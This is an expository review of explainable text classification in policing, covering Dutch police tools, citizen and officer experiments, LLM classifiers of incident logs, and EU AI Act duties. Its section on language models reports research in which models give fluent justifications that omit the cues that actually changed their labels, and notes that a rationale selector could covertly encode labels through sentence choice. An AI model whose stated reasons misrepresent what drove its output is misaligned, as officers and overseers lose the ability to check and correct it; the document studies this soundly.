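The usual remedy for inflated scores is calibration, which rescales them using pairs of texts whose authorship is known. The texts should resemble those in the case, but comparable threat letters are rare. Barlow and colleagues instead propose a correction that needs no such pairs:

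corrected total = total × number of tokens that occur only once / number of all tokens

In tests on 15 collections, none of them threat letters, this did better than ordinary calibration about 45% of the time.

Suppose a note has 300 tokens after masking, 60 of which occur only once, and a LambdaG total of 20. The corrected total is 20 × 60/300 = 4, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10⁴. If the correction is accurate, the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if the suspect wrote the note than if someone else did.

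The probability that the suspect wrote the text depends on both the likelihood ratio and the number of other possible authors. With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the probability is only about 1% if the author could equally well be any of a million people, but about 99.9% if other evidence has reduced the possible authors to ten. If the police found the suspect through a dialect profile, the comparison texts should come from people in his region. Otherwise, part of the 10,000 may reflect grammar that he shares with his neighbours, and the police would be counting his dialect twice.

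## What officers and citizens do with explanations

Most people who receive an explanation from a police classifier have nothing to check it against, unlike a dialectologist, who can look up a highlighted word in an atlas. Researchers, many of them connected with the Dutch police, have studied what these people want from an explanation and whether they follow the advice that comes with it, but it is harder to find out whether they make better decisions.

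### Staff who already use a text classifier

For *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues (2024) interviewed Dutch police employees who use a text classifier to examine what they need from an explanation and how they interpret the elements of its design. The employees considered usability and usefulness very important and placed less value on interpretability and understandability.

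This seems odd, since explanations are supposed to help people understand something, but the work itself probably accounts for it. *The National Police Lab AI* (Bex, 2023), a presentation by the lab's scientific director, describes a type of search in which a program proposes documents one at a time and learns from the user's judgment of whether each is relevant. Someone doing this all day wants to find the important passage and move on. A highlighted sentence saves time even if the user doesn't know how the program chose it, and a bad suggestion wastes little time.

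The interviews show what users prefer, but as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, users cannot recognise a faithful explanation just by looking at it. Their preferences are therefore much less useful for choosing the method that calculates the scores than for designing the layout of a display.

People can also read a display correctly without fully understanding it. The Utrecht master's thesis *A User-Centered Explainable AI Visualization Study for Enhancing Decision Making* describes work with the police lab on a way to show decision makers in public order and safety why a model had assigned a certain risk. The decision makers could identify the characteristics that had influenced the classification, and the tool made their decisions easier, but they did not fully understand the explanation. Readers of word scores could easily be in the same position if they do not know which method produced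 the scores.

The British investigators whom Nowack and colleagues interviewed did want reasons for predictions. They were describing what they wanted from a tool, whereas the Dutch employees already used one. People may want reasons until they learn from experience when a tool tends to be wrong, and then pay less attention to them. Interviewing the same staff before and after they start using a tool would test this. Nowack and colleagues also describe the general attitudes in the Dutch study as positive, but cite another study in which police officers had mixed views of AI.

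Training might help with some of the misunderstandings. In *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*, Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues at Europol's Innovation Lab call explanation methods the most promising way to bridge the gap between people and AI, but only after people have learned more about AI. They add that no known method guarantees a full account of how a model works, so officers also need to learn how much to doubt an explanation.

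### Showing sentences instead of word scores

A rationale is a passage of the input text offered as the reason for a label. Bex gives the example of a program that must determine whether the writer of a complaint paid for a product. One complainant writes that he paid for a bicycle in good faith. Another is still waiting for two bottles of champagne and says he hasn't transferred the money yet. A word display could highlight "transferred" and leave out "haven't", while a rationale made of whole sentences would include both and let the officer check the label by reading the sentence.

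Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, describe a design that makes the rationale part of the classification:

1. One model reads the full text and selects some of its sentences.
2. The program discards the rest of the text.
3. A second model assigns the label from the selected sentences alone.

This guarantees that the second model cannot use a sentence that the officer does not see. In the Rotterdam sextortion report, the sentence "Complainant advised to save all chats" could have raised the score only if the first model had selected it. The investigator would have seen it on screen and might have noticed the problem. An attribution method offers no such guarantee, because it estimates the influence of the words after the model has scored the text.

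The rationale is guaranteed to show what the second model received but, as Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues point out, it does not show how the model used it. If the selected sentence is "I paid the man in Groningen in good faith", the model may be responding to "Groningen", yet the highlighted sentence would look just as convincing.

The first model can also pass on information through its choice of sentences. Developers sometimes train the two models together, rewarding them for correct labels. The first model might then learn to select the opening sentence if the complainant has paid and the closing sentence if he hasn't. The second model would only have to recognise an opening sentence to get the label right. This is an extreme case, but Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues warn that such rationales may have little connection with the output. Developers can check for this by giving the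 second model sentences that people have selected. If it can no longer identify whether the complainant has paid, it was probably relying on the first model's choices.

The Utrecht group also built its own neural network, which finds rationales while making its predictions. *Machine-annotated Rationales* (2021) reports that these rationales are faithful and similar to those people choose. The group measured both properties and also asked users to evaluate the results. The network did not learn from examples of human rationales, which is an advantage because a model trained to imitate people's highlights may select what a person would have selected, whatever it actually used.

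A Utrecht master's thesis with the same main title, *Machine-annotated rationales*, compared four approaches and found a trade-off between how faithful the rationales were and how well end users could interpret them. One would expect this if classifiers sometimes rely on odd fragments of text, since a faithful explanation has to show them.

Similarity to human rationales is a doubtful standard for judging explanations. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues report that people who agree on a label often mark different passages, and that one study found systematic differences between demographic groups. Rationales also depend on the instructions given to annotators. Suppose an annotator is told to mark every threatening sentence in a chat and marks four, while a model selects one of them. The model's precision is 100% but its recall is 25%, so it would do badly in a test based on recall, even though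 one clear threat is enough for an officer to open the chat.

Human rationales may be more useful for checking the labels. In several studies, annotators took at most twice as long on simple tasks when asked to highlight their reasons. Highlighting can also reduce their mistakes. If the officer who labelled VeriPol's training data had marked the passages that convinced him, outsiders could have checked whether he was treating a lack of detail as a sign of lying.

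### A fraud system that gives reasons

Since September 2019, the Dutch police have used a tool that assesses reports of online trading fraud by applying explicit rules. According to Bex, the police receive over 40,000 reports of alleged online fraud a year. Some do not describe fraud, for example because the seller sent the wrong product or the buyer never paid.

The complainant fills in a form and tells the story in his own words. The tool extracts basic facts from the text, such as whether he has paid, and asks him to confirm them. It then applies rules with exceptions, based on the Dutch criminal code and police policy. Bex lists the facts and conclusions in the legal model. In simplified form, they could fit together like this:

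- The seller did not send the product if it has not arrived and the buyer has waited long enough, unless there was a delivery failure.
- The seller deceived the buyer if he gave a false location or used a false website.
- The case is presumably fraud if the buyer paid, the seller did not send the product and the seller deceived the buyer.

In Bex's fictitious report, a seller says he lives far away and will send a bicycle. The buyer pays, receives nothing and discovers on Facebook that the seller lives nearby. The tool extracts three facts: the buyer paid, the bicycle has not arrived, and the seller gave a false location. It then checks whether more information could change the conclusion. Here it could, so the tool asks whether the buyer has waited and whether delivery failed. If the buyer had not paid, no answer could lead to "presumably fraud" under the simplified rules, and the tool could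 stop asking. According to the Algorithm Register, the tool can explain why a question is unnecessary.

Suppose the buyer has waited only three days. In Bex's sample response, the tool does not classify the case as fraud, gives the reason that he did not wait at least five days, and recommends that he not file a report yet. He can count the days himself. If he has in fact waited six, he can correct the mistake, and if he thinks five days is too long, he can object to the rule.

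The explanation is faithful to the tool's reasoning because it cites the rule the tool used to reach its conclusion. It does not explain how the tool extracted the facts. If the tool records "I haven't transferred the money yet" as a payment, the rules will produce a wrong conclusion with an orderly explanation. Asking the complainant to confirm the facts gives him a chance to catch this error without knowing which words caused it.

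Some reasons are harder to check. One possible reason for advising someone not to file a report is that a police system lists the web shop as trustworthy, according to ALGOPOL's *Increasing trust in the police* (2021), a news item from a Dutch research project on police algorithms. Customers cheated by a listed shop cannot see how it got on the list, so they may have to choose between trusting their own experience and trusting the police.

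Police analysts have more ways to check a reason. Bex describes a related system that looks for fraudulent web shops and builds arguments from what it finds. If a shop displays a certification logo but the certifying company does not know the shop, the system concludes that the logo is fake. An analyst who finds no such logo on the site can defeat that argument. In an informal evaluation, the system classified fraudulent shops with 90% accuracy, but one comment was "I have to check the website myself anyway". Bex concluded that the system was useful but that work processes needed to change.

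This approach works for online fraud because the subject is narrow and the legal rules are known. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for recognising an invented robbery from its wording. A force could write a rule such as "a helmet suggests a false report", and the explanation would be easy to follow, but the rule would be no better justified than VeriPol's weight for "helmet".

### Two experiments with citizens

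In *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2021) built a mock version of the fraud tool to test whether explanations affect trust. Participants used it to report an online fraud, received a recommendation with a randomly assigned explanation, and then decided whether to file the report anyway.

The first experiment had 717 participants. Some explanations described how the tool reached its recommendation, some gave a reason for it, and others did both. The second experiment had 1,005 participants and added instructions for getting the outcome they wanted. In the bicycle case, this might be advice to come back after five days.

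*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), the published article on both experiments, reports that any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues describe the effect of the instructions in the second experiment as limited but real. Bex reports that 40–60% of participants who received no explanation filed a report despite being advised not to, compared with 20–35% of those who received one.

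In January 2021, ALGOPOL published figures that suggested a larger effect. Among users of the real tool who were advised not to file, 72% had filed anyway, and the project said that giving a reason could reduce this to 9.4%, the rate in the experiment. A comparison within the experiment is fairer, because its participants were doing an exercise and had less reason to insist than users who believed that a real seller had cheated them. The 9.4% is well below the 20–35% that Bex reported later, and neither source explains the difference. Nieuwenhuizen added reasons to the real tool's advice against filing, and expected to learn over the following months whether they worked as well in practice.

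The accounts also differ on which explanations worked. ALGOPOL reported that giving reasons had a substantial effect and describing the procedure only a small one. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues later found little difference between the types. The 2025 article suggests that citizens may trust a recommendation more because they see the government making an effort to explain it, whatever the explanation contains. If so, a bad explanation might increase trust almost as much as a good one.

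The experiments could not test whether trust depended on the advice being right, because every participant saw the same recommendation. This matters because an explanation could also discourage real victims from filing. Suppose the tool advises 1,000 people not to file a report, and 100 of them are victims of fraud. Suppose also that half of each group files anyway without an explanation, but only 30% with one. The explanation then saves the police a lot of work by reducing reports from others from 450 to 270, but it also reduces reports from victims from 50 to 30.

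The result would be better if victims could recognise bad advice. A victim who has waited ten days has a good reason to file if the explanation says he did not wait five. If 80 of the 100 victims filed because they noticed such a mistake, the explanation would help both them and the police. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a reason that contradicts their account. If those participants filed as rarely as everyone else, the explanation would be persuading people without informing them.

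People can ignore the advice, and the police process every report regardless of it. The harm therefore comes from reports that victims never file, which will not appear in police figures.

### Trust, agreement and accuracy

An explanation can raise trust, meaning how much people say they rely on a classifier, without changing what they do. It can also raise agreement, the share of their decisions that match the classifier's, without making those decisions more accurate. Appropriate reliance means following the classifier when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

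Suppose officers have to decide whether each of 100 reports concerns sextortion, and a classifier is right about 80 of them. One group of officers sees no highlighted words. A second sees highlights that always look convincing, and a third sees highlights that reveal when the classifier relied on something irrelevant.

| Display | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Agreement | Accuracy |
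|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70% | 70% |
| Convincing highlights | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 74% |
| Revealing highlights | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78% | 86% |

The convincing highlights raise accuracy by four points, but only because the officers follow a fairly good classifier more often. A researcher who measured only accuracy would judge the highlights a success and miss that the officers accept 18 of the classifier's 20 mistakes instead of 10. Following the classifier every time would have given them 80% accuracy, and only the third group does better than that.

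The difference becomes clearer if the classifier gets worse, for example because offenders change their methods. If r is the classifier's accuracy, then

officers' accuracy = r × share followed when right + (1 − r) × share overruled when wrong

If r falls to 60% and the officers keep their habits, their accuracy is 65% without highlights, 58% with convincing highlights and 82% with revealing ones. An experiment that uses a single, accurate classifier would not show that convincing highlights can lower accuracy.

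Highlights can help a reader spot a classifier's mistake only if the reader can tell a good reason from a bad one. An investigator who sees "Complainant advised to save all chats" highlighted knows that the sentence has nothing to do with sextortion, but an officer who sees "basically" highlighted in an alibi cannot tell whether the classifier has found a sign of lying or one speaker's habit. Word highlights are therefore most likely to help when an officer could have found the answer by reading the text, and in those cases they mainly save time.

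Researchers sometimes evaluate rationales by asking people to classify a text from the highlighted passages alone. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues report that people can do this accurately with passages chosen by other people. Such a test can show that the passages contain enough information for the label, but not that officers decide better when they see the full text, the classifier's output and the highlights together. In that setting, the highlights may also make a wrong output more persuasive.

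### Officers who follow advice they already agree with

Experiments suggest that police officers' minds are hard to change. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested Dutch officers with a mock predictive policing system, which did not classify text. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. Adding an explanation did not affect their trust.

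An officer who follows a classifier's advice only when she agrees with it makes the same decisions she would make without it. Suppose she and the classifier are each right in about 70% of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree in 58% of cases and are right in 84% of those, so she has good reason to feel more confident when they agree, but her overall accuracy is still 70%.

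The classifier could help her more in the other 42% of cases, where they disagree and each is right half the time. If she took a second look at these and got 80% of them right, her overall accuracy would rise to 83%. She would only need to treat disagreement as a reason to check, without trusting the classifier more than herself. An explanation could help by showing her what to look at again.

Selten and colleagues see an advantage in the officers' behaviour, because officers who use their own judgement can correct faulty recommendations. But a fair system may do little to correct an officer's prejudices. With a detector like VeriPol, an officer who already doubted a complainant might take a flag, and the word "helmet" highlighted in her report, as confirmation, while one who believed her might ignore both. The explanation would then make each officer more certain but no more likely to be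 right.

A newer experiment, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), tested text, visual and combined explanations of predictive policing recommendations on retired police officers and laypeople. The combined form increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve decisions, and none of the forms led to appropriate trust. A police force that measured only officers' trust might have adopted the combined form as an improvement.

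The two experiments had different results on whether explanations raise officers' trust. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the newer experiment tested several forms of explanation and retired officers may respond differently from working ones. Neither experiment provides much evidence that explanations make officers more discerning. Explanations of text classifiers might work better in some tasks, because an officer can check a highlighted sentence against the rest of the report but cannot check a predicted burglary before it happens. Lie detection is an exception, since reading a statement does not reveal whether the event took place.

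### Measuring appropriate reliance

Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer argue in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025) that laboratory studies of people in general and studies of real applications both have limitations for police work. They treat an explanation as one of several factors that affect whether an officer relies appropriately on a recommendation, along with characteristics of the person, the task and the organisation. Ideally, an explanation gives the officer reasons to follow, reject or cross-check the recommendation.

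Researchers can measure accuracy in a laboratory because they can choose cases with known answers and decide at random who sees an explanation. But their participants usually have no backlog of cases, no supervisor and no victim waiting for a call. Officers in a police station have all of these, and the right answer is often unknown, as it was for most of the complaints that VeriPol scored.

Researchers could ask serving officers to judge closed cases whose outcomes had been established independently of the classifier, giving them about as much time as they have at work. They would include cases where the classifier was wrong and assign explanations at random. One group should see randomly highlighted words. If those raised accuracy as much as the real word scores did, the improvement from the real scores would not come from information about the classifier.

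Such a study has to be large to detect small improvements. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 74% with 80% probability takes about 2,000 judgements per group, and more if each officer judges several cases. Detecting a rise to 86% would take only about 100. A trial with a few dozen cases at one station could therefore miss an improvement that would matter across a whole police force.

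The value of cross-checking also depends on whom it burdens. An investigator can cross-check a sextortion flag in a few minutes by reading the report, but cross-checking a wrong VeriPol flag could force a robbery victim to defend her story in a second interview.

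## Language models that classify a report and state their reasons

A large language model can give an officer a reason in ordinary sentences instead of coloured words. It is a neural network trained to continue a text one token at a time, and most current models are also trained to follow written instructions. An analyst can so describe a category in plain English, paste in a police report, and ask for a label with a justification. The justification may read well but not show what produced the label.

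### From a written instruction to a label

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, used a language model to look for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness in British police incident logs. For mental ill health, the exchange has two steps:

1. The first instruction tells the model to quote at most two passages that may indicate mental ill health. If it finds none, it replies that there is no evidence and the exchange ends.
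2. The second instruction asks for a short justification followed by a label. The label is "strong" if a passage directly mentions mental ill health, "moderate" if mental ill health is the most likely explanation, and "weak" if there are better explanations.

The model bases each new token on the instructions, the log and everything it has already written. When it writes the label, its input therefore includes its own quotes and justification. These can influence the label, but so can any other part of the log.

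### Nearly 3,000 British incident logs

The study covered 2,977 logs from one unnamed force. The logs were too sensitive to send to an outside service, so the researchers ran a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, in a secure university system. It followed the instructions poorly until they trained it on 10,000 examples that a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, had produced from public police records in Boston.

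The researchers split long logs into segments, classified each segment five times and merged the results into three labels. One reviewer then checked the labels of 250 segments. The last two columns of the table give the share of all incidents with any sign of the problem, before and after a statistical correction based on this review.

| Problem | "No evidence" confirmed | "Uncertain" confirmed | "Strong evidence" confirmed | Share before | Share after |
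|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 126 of 131 | 9 of 62 | 57 of 57 | 29.4% | 22.9% |
| Substance misuse | 165 of 166 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 34 | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Alcohol dependence | 169 of 170 | 27 of 54 | 25 of 26 | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Homelessness | 171 of 171 | 5 of 50 | 29 of 29 | 9.7% | 2.9% |

The model was good at ruling problems out, but the reviewer agreed with only 52 of the 216 "uncertain" labels. Among other mistakes, the model took hotel stays as signs of homelessness and hospital visits as signs of mental ill health. An officer who checked the quotes behind these mistakes would find them in the log, because the model's error was in interpreting them.

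Single runs were even less reliable. Some segments got "no evidence" in one run and "strong" in another, and an officer who saw only one run would get a confident justification for whichever label came up. Relins and Birks conclude that the method can estimate how common these problems are, after a lot of human review, but they argue strongly against using it to triage or flag individual cases. The labels were produced for research, and the force did not use them in its work.

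By contrast, *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) used a model called Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. Jev coded 195,857 Texas police crash narratives with a set of 27 questions and reached an F1 of 0.908 against human labels. Of two leading language models tested on the same records, one scored 0.059 higher and the other about the same. This was also research. Its results suggest that a police force could give up written reasons without losing much accuracy, at least for factual questions about crashes.

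### What changes for attribution

The instruction is part of the input, so it can affect the label as much as the report does. In *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2024) gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama model 4,000 Boston police narratives with two instructions. One quoted definitions written for human coders, and the other was a version the researchers had refined by studying the models' mistakes. The model labelled 26.5% of the narratives positive for alcohol dependence with the first instruction and 0.5% with the second. An explanation that scored only the narrative's words would omit the main reason for many of those labels.

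The output has changed too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a language model produces a sequence instead of a single number, so a developer must first decide which part of it to explain. The obvious choice is the label, but its probability depends on the justification before it:

P(label | input) = Σ P(justification | input) × P(label | input, justification)

The sum covers every justification the model might write. Suppose the model writes "He is becoming more persistent" and then labels a harassment report "high risk" with a probability of 99%. If a developer deletes "waited outside her work" from the report but keeps the justification, the probability may fall only to 98%, because the justification already supports the label. If the model writes a new justification for the shortened report, the probability may fall to 60%. The second test is the right one for measuring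 how the passage affected the result.

Users of many commercial models also cannot see the numbers that attribution methods need. According to *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), users of proprietary services have no access to gradients or attention weights. Some services also withhold token probabilities. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) gave Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as examples at the time, and showed how to estimate the probabilities by running a model many times and counting its answers.

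Deletion, LIME and sampled Shapley values still work on such services, but they become slow. Deleting each word of a 200-word report in turn means testing 201 versions, counting the original. If the developer runs each version 100 times to estimate how often it gets the label, the 20,100 runs take about five and a half hours at one second each. Even then, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 14 percentage points between two versions. Deleting whole sentences is faster, since a report with 12 sentences needs 1,300 runs, which take about 22 minutes.

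Asking for the label before the justification would also save time if the service returns token probabilities, because each version would need only one run. But this changes the instruction, which may change the labels. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that merely asking a model to explain itself can make its predictions worse.

A force that runs its own model, as Relins and Birks did, keeps sensitive reports in-house and has more ways to examine the classifier. It can calculate gradients or use a method such as *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025), which adds limited noise to the numbers representing each token and measures how well the model's output withstands it. *Noiser* did better than existing gradient, attention and deletion-type methods in tests on six language models.

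### Testing a stated reason against a measured cause

A stated reason is text that the model generates, while a measured cause is a change in the input that changes the label. The standard way to compare them is as follows:

1. Classify a text and record the label.
2. Insert or change one cue, leave everything else alone, and classify the text again.
3. If the label changes, check whether the justification cites the cue.

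Suppose a police force uses a model to label harassment reports as high or low risk and give a one-sentence reason. One report reads, "Complainant lives in Northgate. Her former partner waited outside her work twice this week and sent eleven messages. He made no threats." The model labels it low risk and gives the reason "the contact is unwanted, but he has made no threats". A tester changes only "Northgate" to "Hillside". The model now labels the report high risk and gives the reason "he waited outside her work twice and keeps contacting her, which suggests escalation". Both reasons rest on facts in the report, and a supervisor who saw only one of them would probably accept it.

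A single changed label could be chance, because the model's answers vary between runs. The tester therefore makes a Northgate and a Hillside version of each of 400 reports. The model labels only the Hillside version high risk in 30 pairs, and only the Northgate version in 6. If the district made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 such tests. Changing the complainant's district from Northgate to Hillside raises the share of high-risk labels by (30 − 6)/400, or 6 percentage points, but none of the model's justifications mentions the district.

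The test does not show why the district matters. Violence may be more common in Hillside, or the model may have picked up the district's reputation from its training data. In either case, some women in Northgate get a lower priority than women in Hillside who report the same events, and nobody could discover this by reading the justifications.

### Results for named models

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found this pattern in tests of seven language models on job, loan and university applications. In one test, they added a sentence about religious affiliation to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt as decisive in one and as outweighed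 by good credit in the other.

All seven models were influenced by something they rarely cited, though not always by the same thing. Six of the seven usually cited religion when it played a part. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, usually without citing the formality. A similar preference in a police classifier could put complainants who write informally at a disadvantage. These effects are small for any one person, and the researchers caution that an uncited influence is not necessarily unfair. Their method can also miss influences, as it detected only 85% of the hidden preferences they deliberately gave a model.

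*Lie to Me* (2026) added hints to questions given to 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. When a hint influenced an answer, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases on average, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. But these rates depend on the method used to judge acknowledgement. With Claude Sonnet as the judge, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0% and the smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think 56.9%. A second automated method reversed their order, scoring them 71.9% and 80.2% respectively. A police force that compared suppliers by a published faithfulness rate could therefore pick a different model depending on which method produced the rate.

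Counting only the cases where a cue mattered also has a loophole, because a model could score perfectly by citing every cue. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, avoid this by including cases where the cue made no difference. Here is an invented set of 100 tests:

| | Reason mentions the cue | Reason omits the cue |
|---|---|---|
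| Cue changed the label | a = 30 | b = 20 |
| Cue did not change the label | c = 10 | d = 40 |

The score is the correlation between influence and mention:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here it is 0.41. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that mentioned cues regardless of their influence would score about 0.

Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both scored near 0 before Cheah and colleagues trained them with rewards for mentioning a cue if it had changed the answer and omitting it otherwise. For randomly inserted words, the scores rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", they rose to 0.664 and 0.607. Training on one kind of cue helped little with the other, where the highest score was 0.178. The rewards also relied on which cues had influenced the models before training, so training may partly have changed the models'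 decisions rather than how accurately they explained them. Models trained only to detect which words affected their answers often still wrote that the word had made no difference.

### Readable reasons and their risks

Written reasons have practical advantages. A program can check that every quoted passage appears in the report, and an officer can read the lines around it. The quotes also helped Relins and Birks find mistakes. A hotel stay quoted as evidence of homelessness, for example, shows that the model has misapplied the category. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted a model's answers to altered questions more accurately when they had seen its explanations, so a stated reason can be informative even if it is incomplete. The explanations also made people more confident, which helps only when their predictions are correct.

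An officer can also ask a language model whether the district affected its label, but the answer is more generated text, so she learns very little from a "no". It is more useful to ask for the smallest edit to the report that would change the label, because she can make the edit and run the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at proposing edits that changed their own decisions. One style of instruction produced smaller edits that were closer to the reasons people gave, but these edits were less faithful. A police force that chose its instruction by how sensible the reasons looked could therefore end up with less faithful explanations.

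The main risk is that a fluent reason, like convincing highlights, persuades officers whether or not it reflects how the model classified the report. An officer who saw "Northgate" highlighted might wonder why, but she would probably see nothing odd in a sentence about escalation.

There is little evidence from policing on how serious this risk is. *Computational text analysis on unstructured police data* (Lukmanjaya, Halmich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 studies published between 2004 and 2024, most of which used older tools. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that language models could do for police in England and Wales, including answering risk-assessment questions from a witness interview, and reports that many are already at the proof-of-concept or trial stage. In the Boston study, changing the race or gender of the people described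 had very little effect on the labels. This is reassuring about those two cues but does not show whether the models' stated reasons were faithful. Relins and Birks checked whether the quoted evidence was relevant but did not test whether it had caused the label.

A police force could fill part of this gap by running tests on its own reports. Testing one suspected cue, such as the district, in two versions of each of 400 reports takes 800 runs, far fewer than the 20,100 needed to score every word of a single report.

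## What courts and the law require of an explanation

A police force can use tests like these to learn how its classifier behaves, but the law determines whether a suspect or judge sees the results. In the European Union, rules on AI and personal data give people some right to learn how software affected a decision about them. Separately, rules of evidence determine whether a court may rely on the software's output. Both sets of rules can apply to the same flag, and an explanation that satisfies the first may not help satisfy the second.

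### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An annex lists these by purpose, so the same neural network could be high-risk in one police unit and not in the next. For law enforcement, the list covers systems intended for:

- assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- use as "polygraphs or similar tools"
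- evaluating the reliability of evidence in an investigation or prosecution
- assessing someone's risk of offending, or their personality traits or past criminal behaviour
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes

A detector of false robbery reports such as VeriPol very probably counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act on two grounds. It is similar to a polygraph, since it looks for signs of lying, and it evaluates the reliability of evidence, since the complaint it scores is evidence. Its simple formula would not exclude it from the Act's definition of AI. In *Algoritmos e inteligencia artificial en el sistema de justicia penal*, Varona considers VeriPol to be AI in the usual sense, unlike two other Spanish risk tools whose algorithms do not learn.

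The Dutch sextortion classifier is probably not on the list, because it sorts reports by subject and does not assess the complainant. The status of the Dutch threat model is less clear. It scores messages, but investigators use the scores to find people in danger, so a lawyer could argue that it assesses the risk of becoming a victim.

A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights and does only a limited job. One such job is a narrow procedural task, and the Act's introductory recitals give the example of sorting incoming documents into categories. Another is a task that only prepares for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or translating files.

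A police force would probably struggle to claim this second exemption for a lie detector, even if an officer always makes the final assessment. The exemption is for systems that do not materially influence the outcome, and a flag can influence a case before that assessment, for example by bringing a robbery victim back for a second interview. The exemption also never covers profiling, which EU law defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including their "reliability" and "behaviour". A lie detector arguably fits that definition even if the force says it evaluates only a text, because the text matters only for what it suggests about the person.

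The provider, usually the developer, decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons. A defence lawyer cannot look the system up in the EU's database, because entries for law enforcement go into a non-public section.

### Transparency, oversight and the right to an explanation

Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate a system is and when it may cause harm. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, with the help of the "interpretation tools and methods available", a phrase Zocholl and colleagues quote from Article 14.

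A word-score display could be such a tool, but the Act does not require one. Zocholl and colleagues note that neither the Act nor the EU's data-protection directive for police sets specific technical requirements. A force could therefore choose SHAP, a set of comparable past reports, or a clear page about error rates. Highlights that look convincing whether or not the classifier is right would be a bad choice. They would nominally count as an interpretation tool, but they would make officers rely too much on the program, which providers must guard against under the same article of the Act.

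Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a police force bases a decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

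Word scores alone would not meet this standard. To explain the system's role, the police would also have to state whether the officer read the report before or after seeing the score, and what the score led her to do. To explain the main elements of the decision, they would have to include any other evidence she relied on. The right also has gaps. A police force could argue that asking someone to come in for an interview is not a decision with significant effects. A criminal charge plainly has such effects, but the force could argue that the charge rests on the interview, not the flag. National law may also restrict the right, and police will often have a reason to keep a live investigation secret.

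### When these duties apply

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply to police systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including these police systems.

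The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the duties on transparency and oversight. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to a different chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that the Act's general application date did not change except for provisions with their own dates, so formally the right began in August 2026. But the article that makes a system high-risk is among the postponed ones. A police force could also argue, and the text would support it, that until December 2027 no system is legally high-risk and so nobody has the right yet.

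Older systems have more time to comply. Under the 2024 text, the duties applied to a system already in use only if its design changed significantly, although public authorities had to make all such systems comply by August 2030. The amendment moved the cut-off for older systems to the new deadline of December 2027, which gives police forces a reason to install a classifier before then.

The amendment also weakened a duty that applies to every classifier, high-risk or not. Organisations that use AI now need only take measures to support their staff's knowledge of it, rather than ensure that staff know enough.

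### The passenger-data judgment

In 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the screening of air passengers' booking data in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19). An EU directive allows authorities to compare the data with "pre-determined criteria" for terrorism and serious crime. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, individual review had found that at least five out of six automated matches were wrong.

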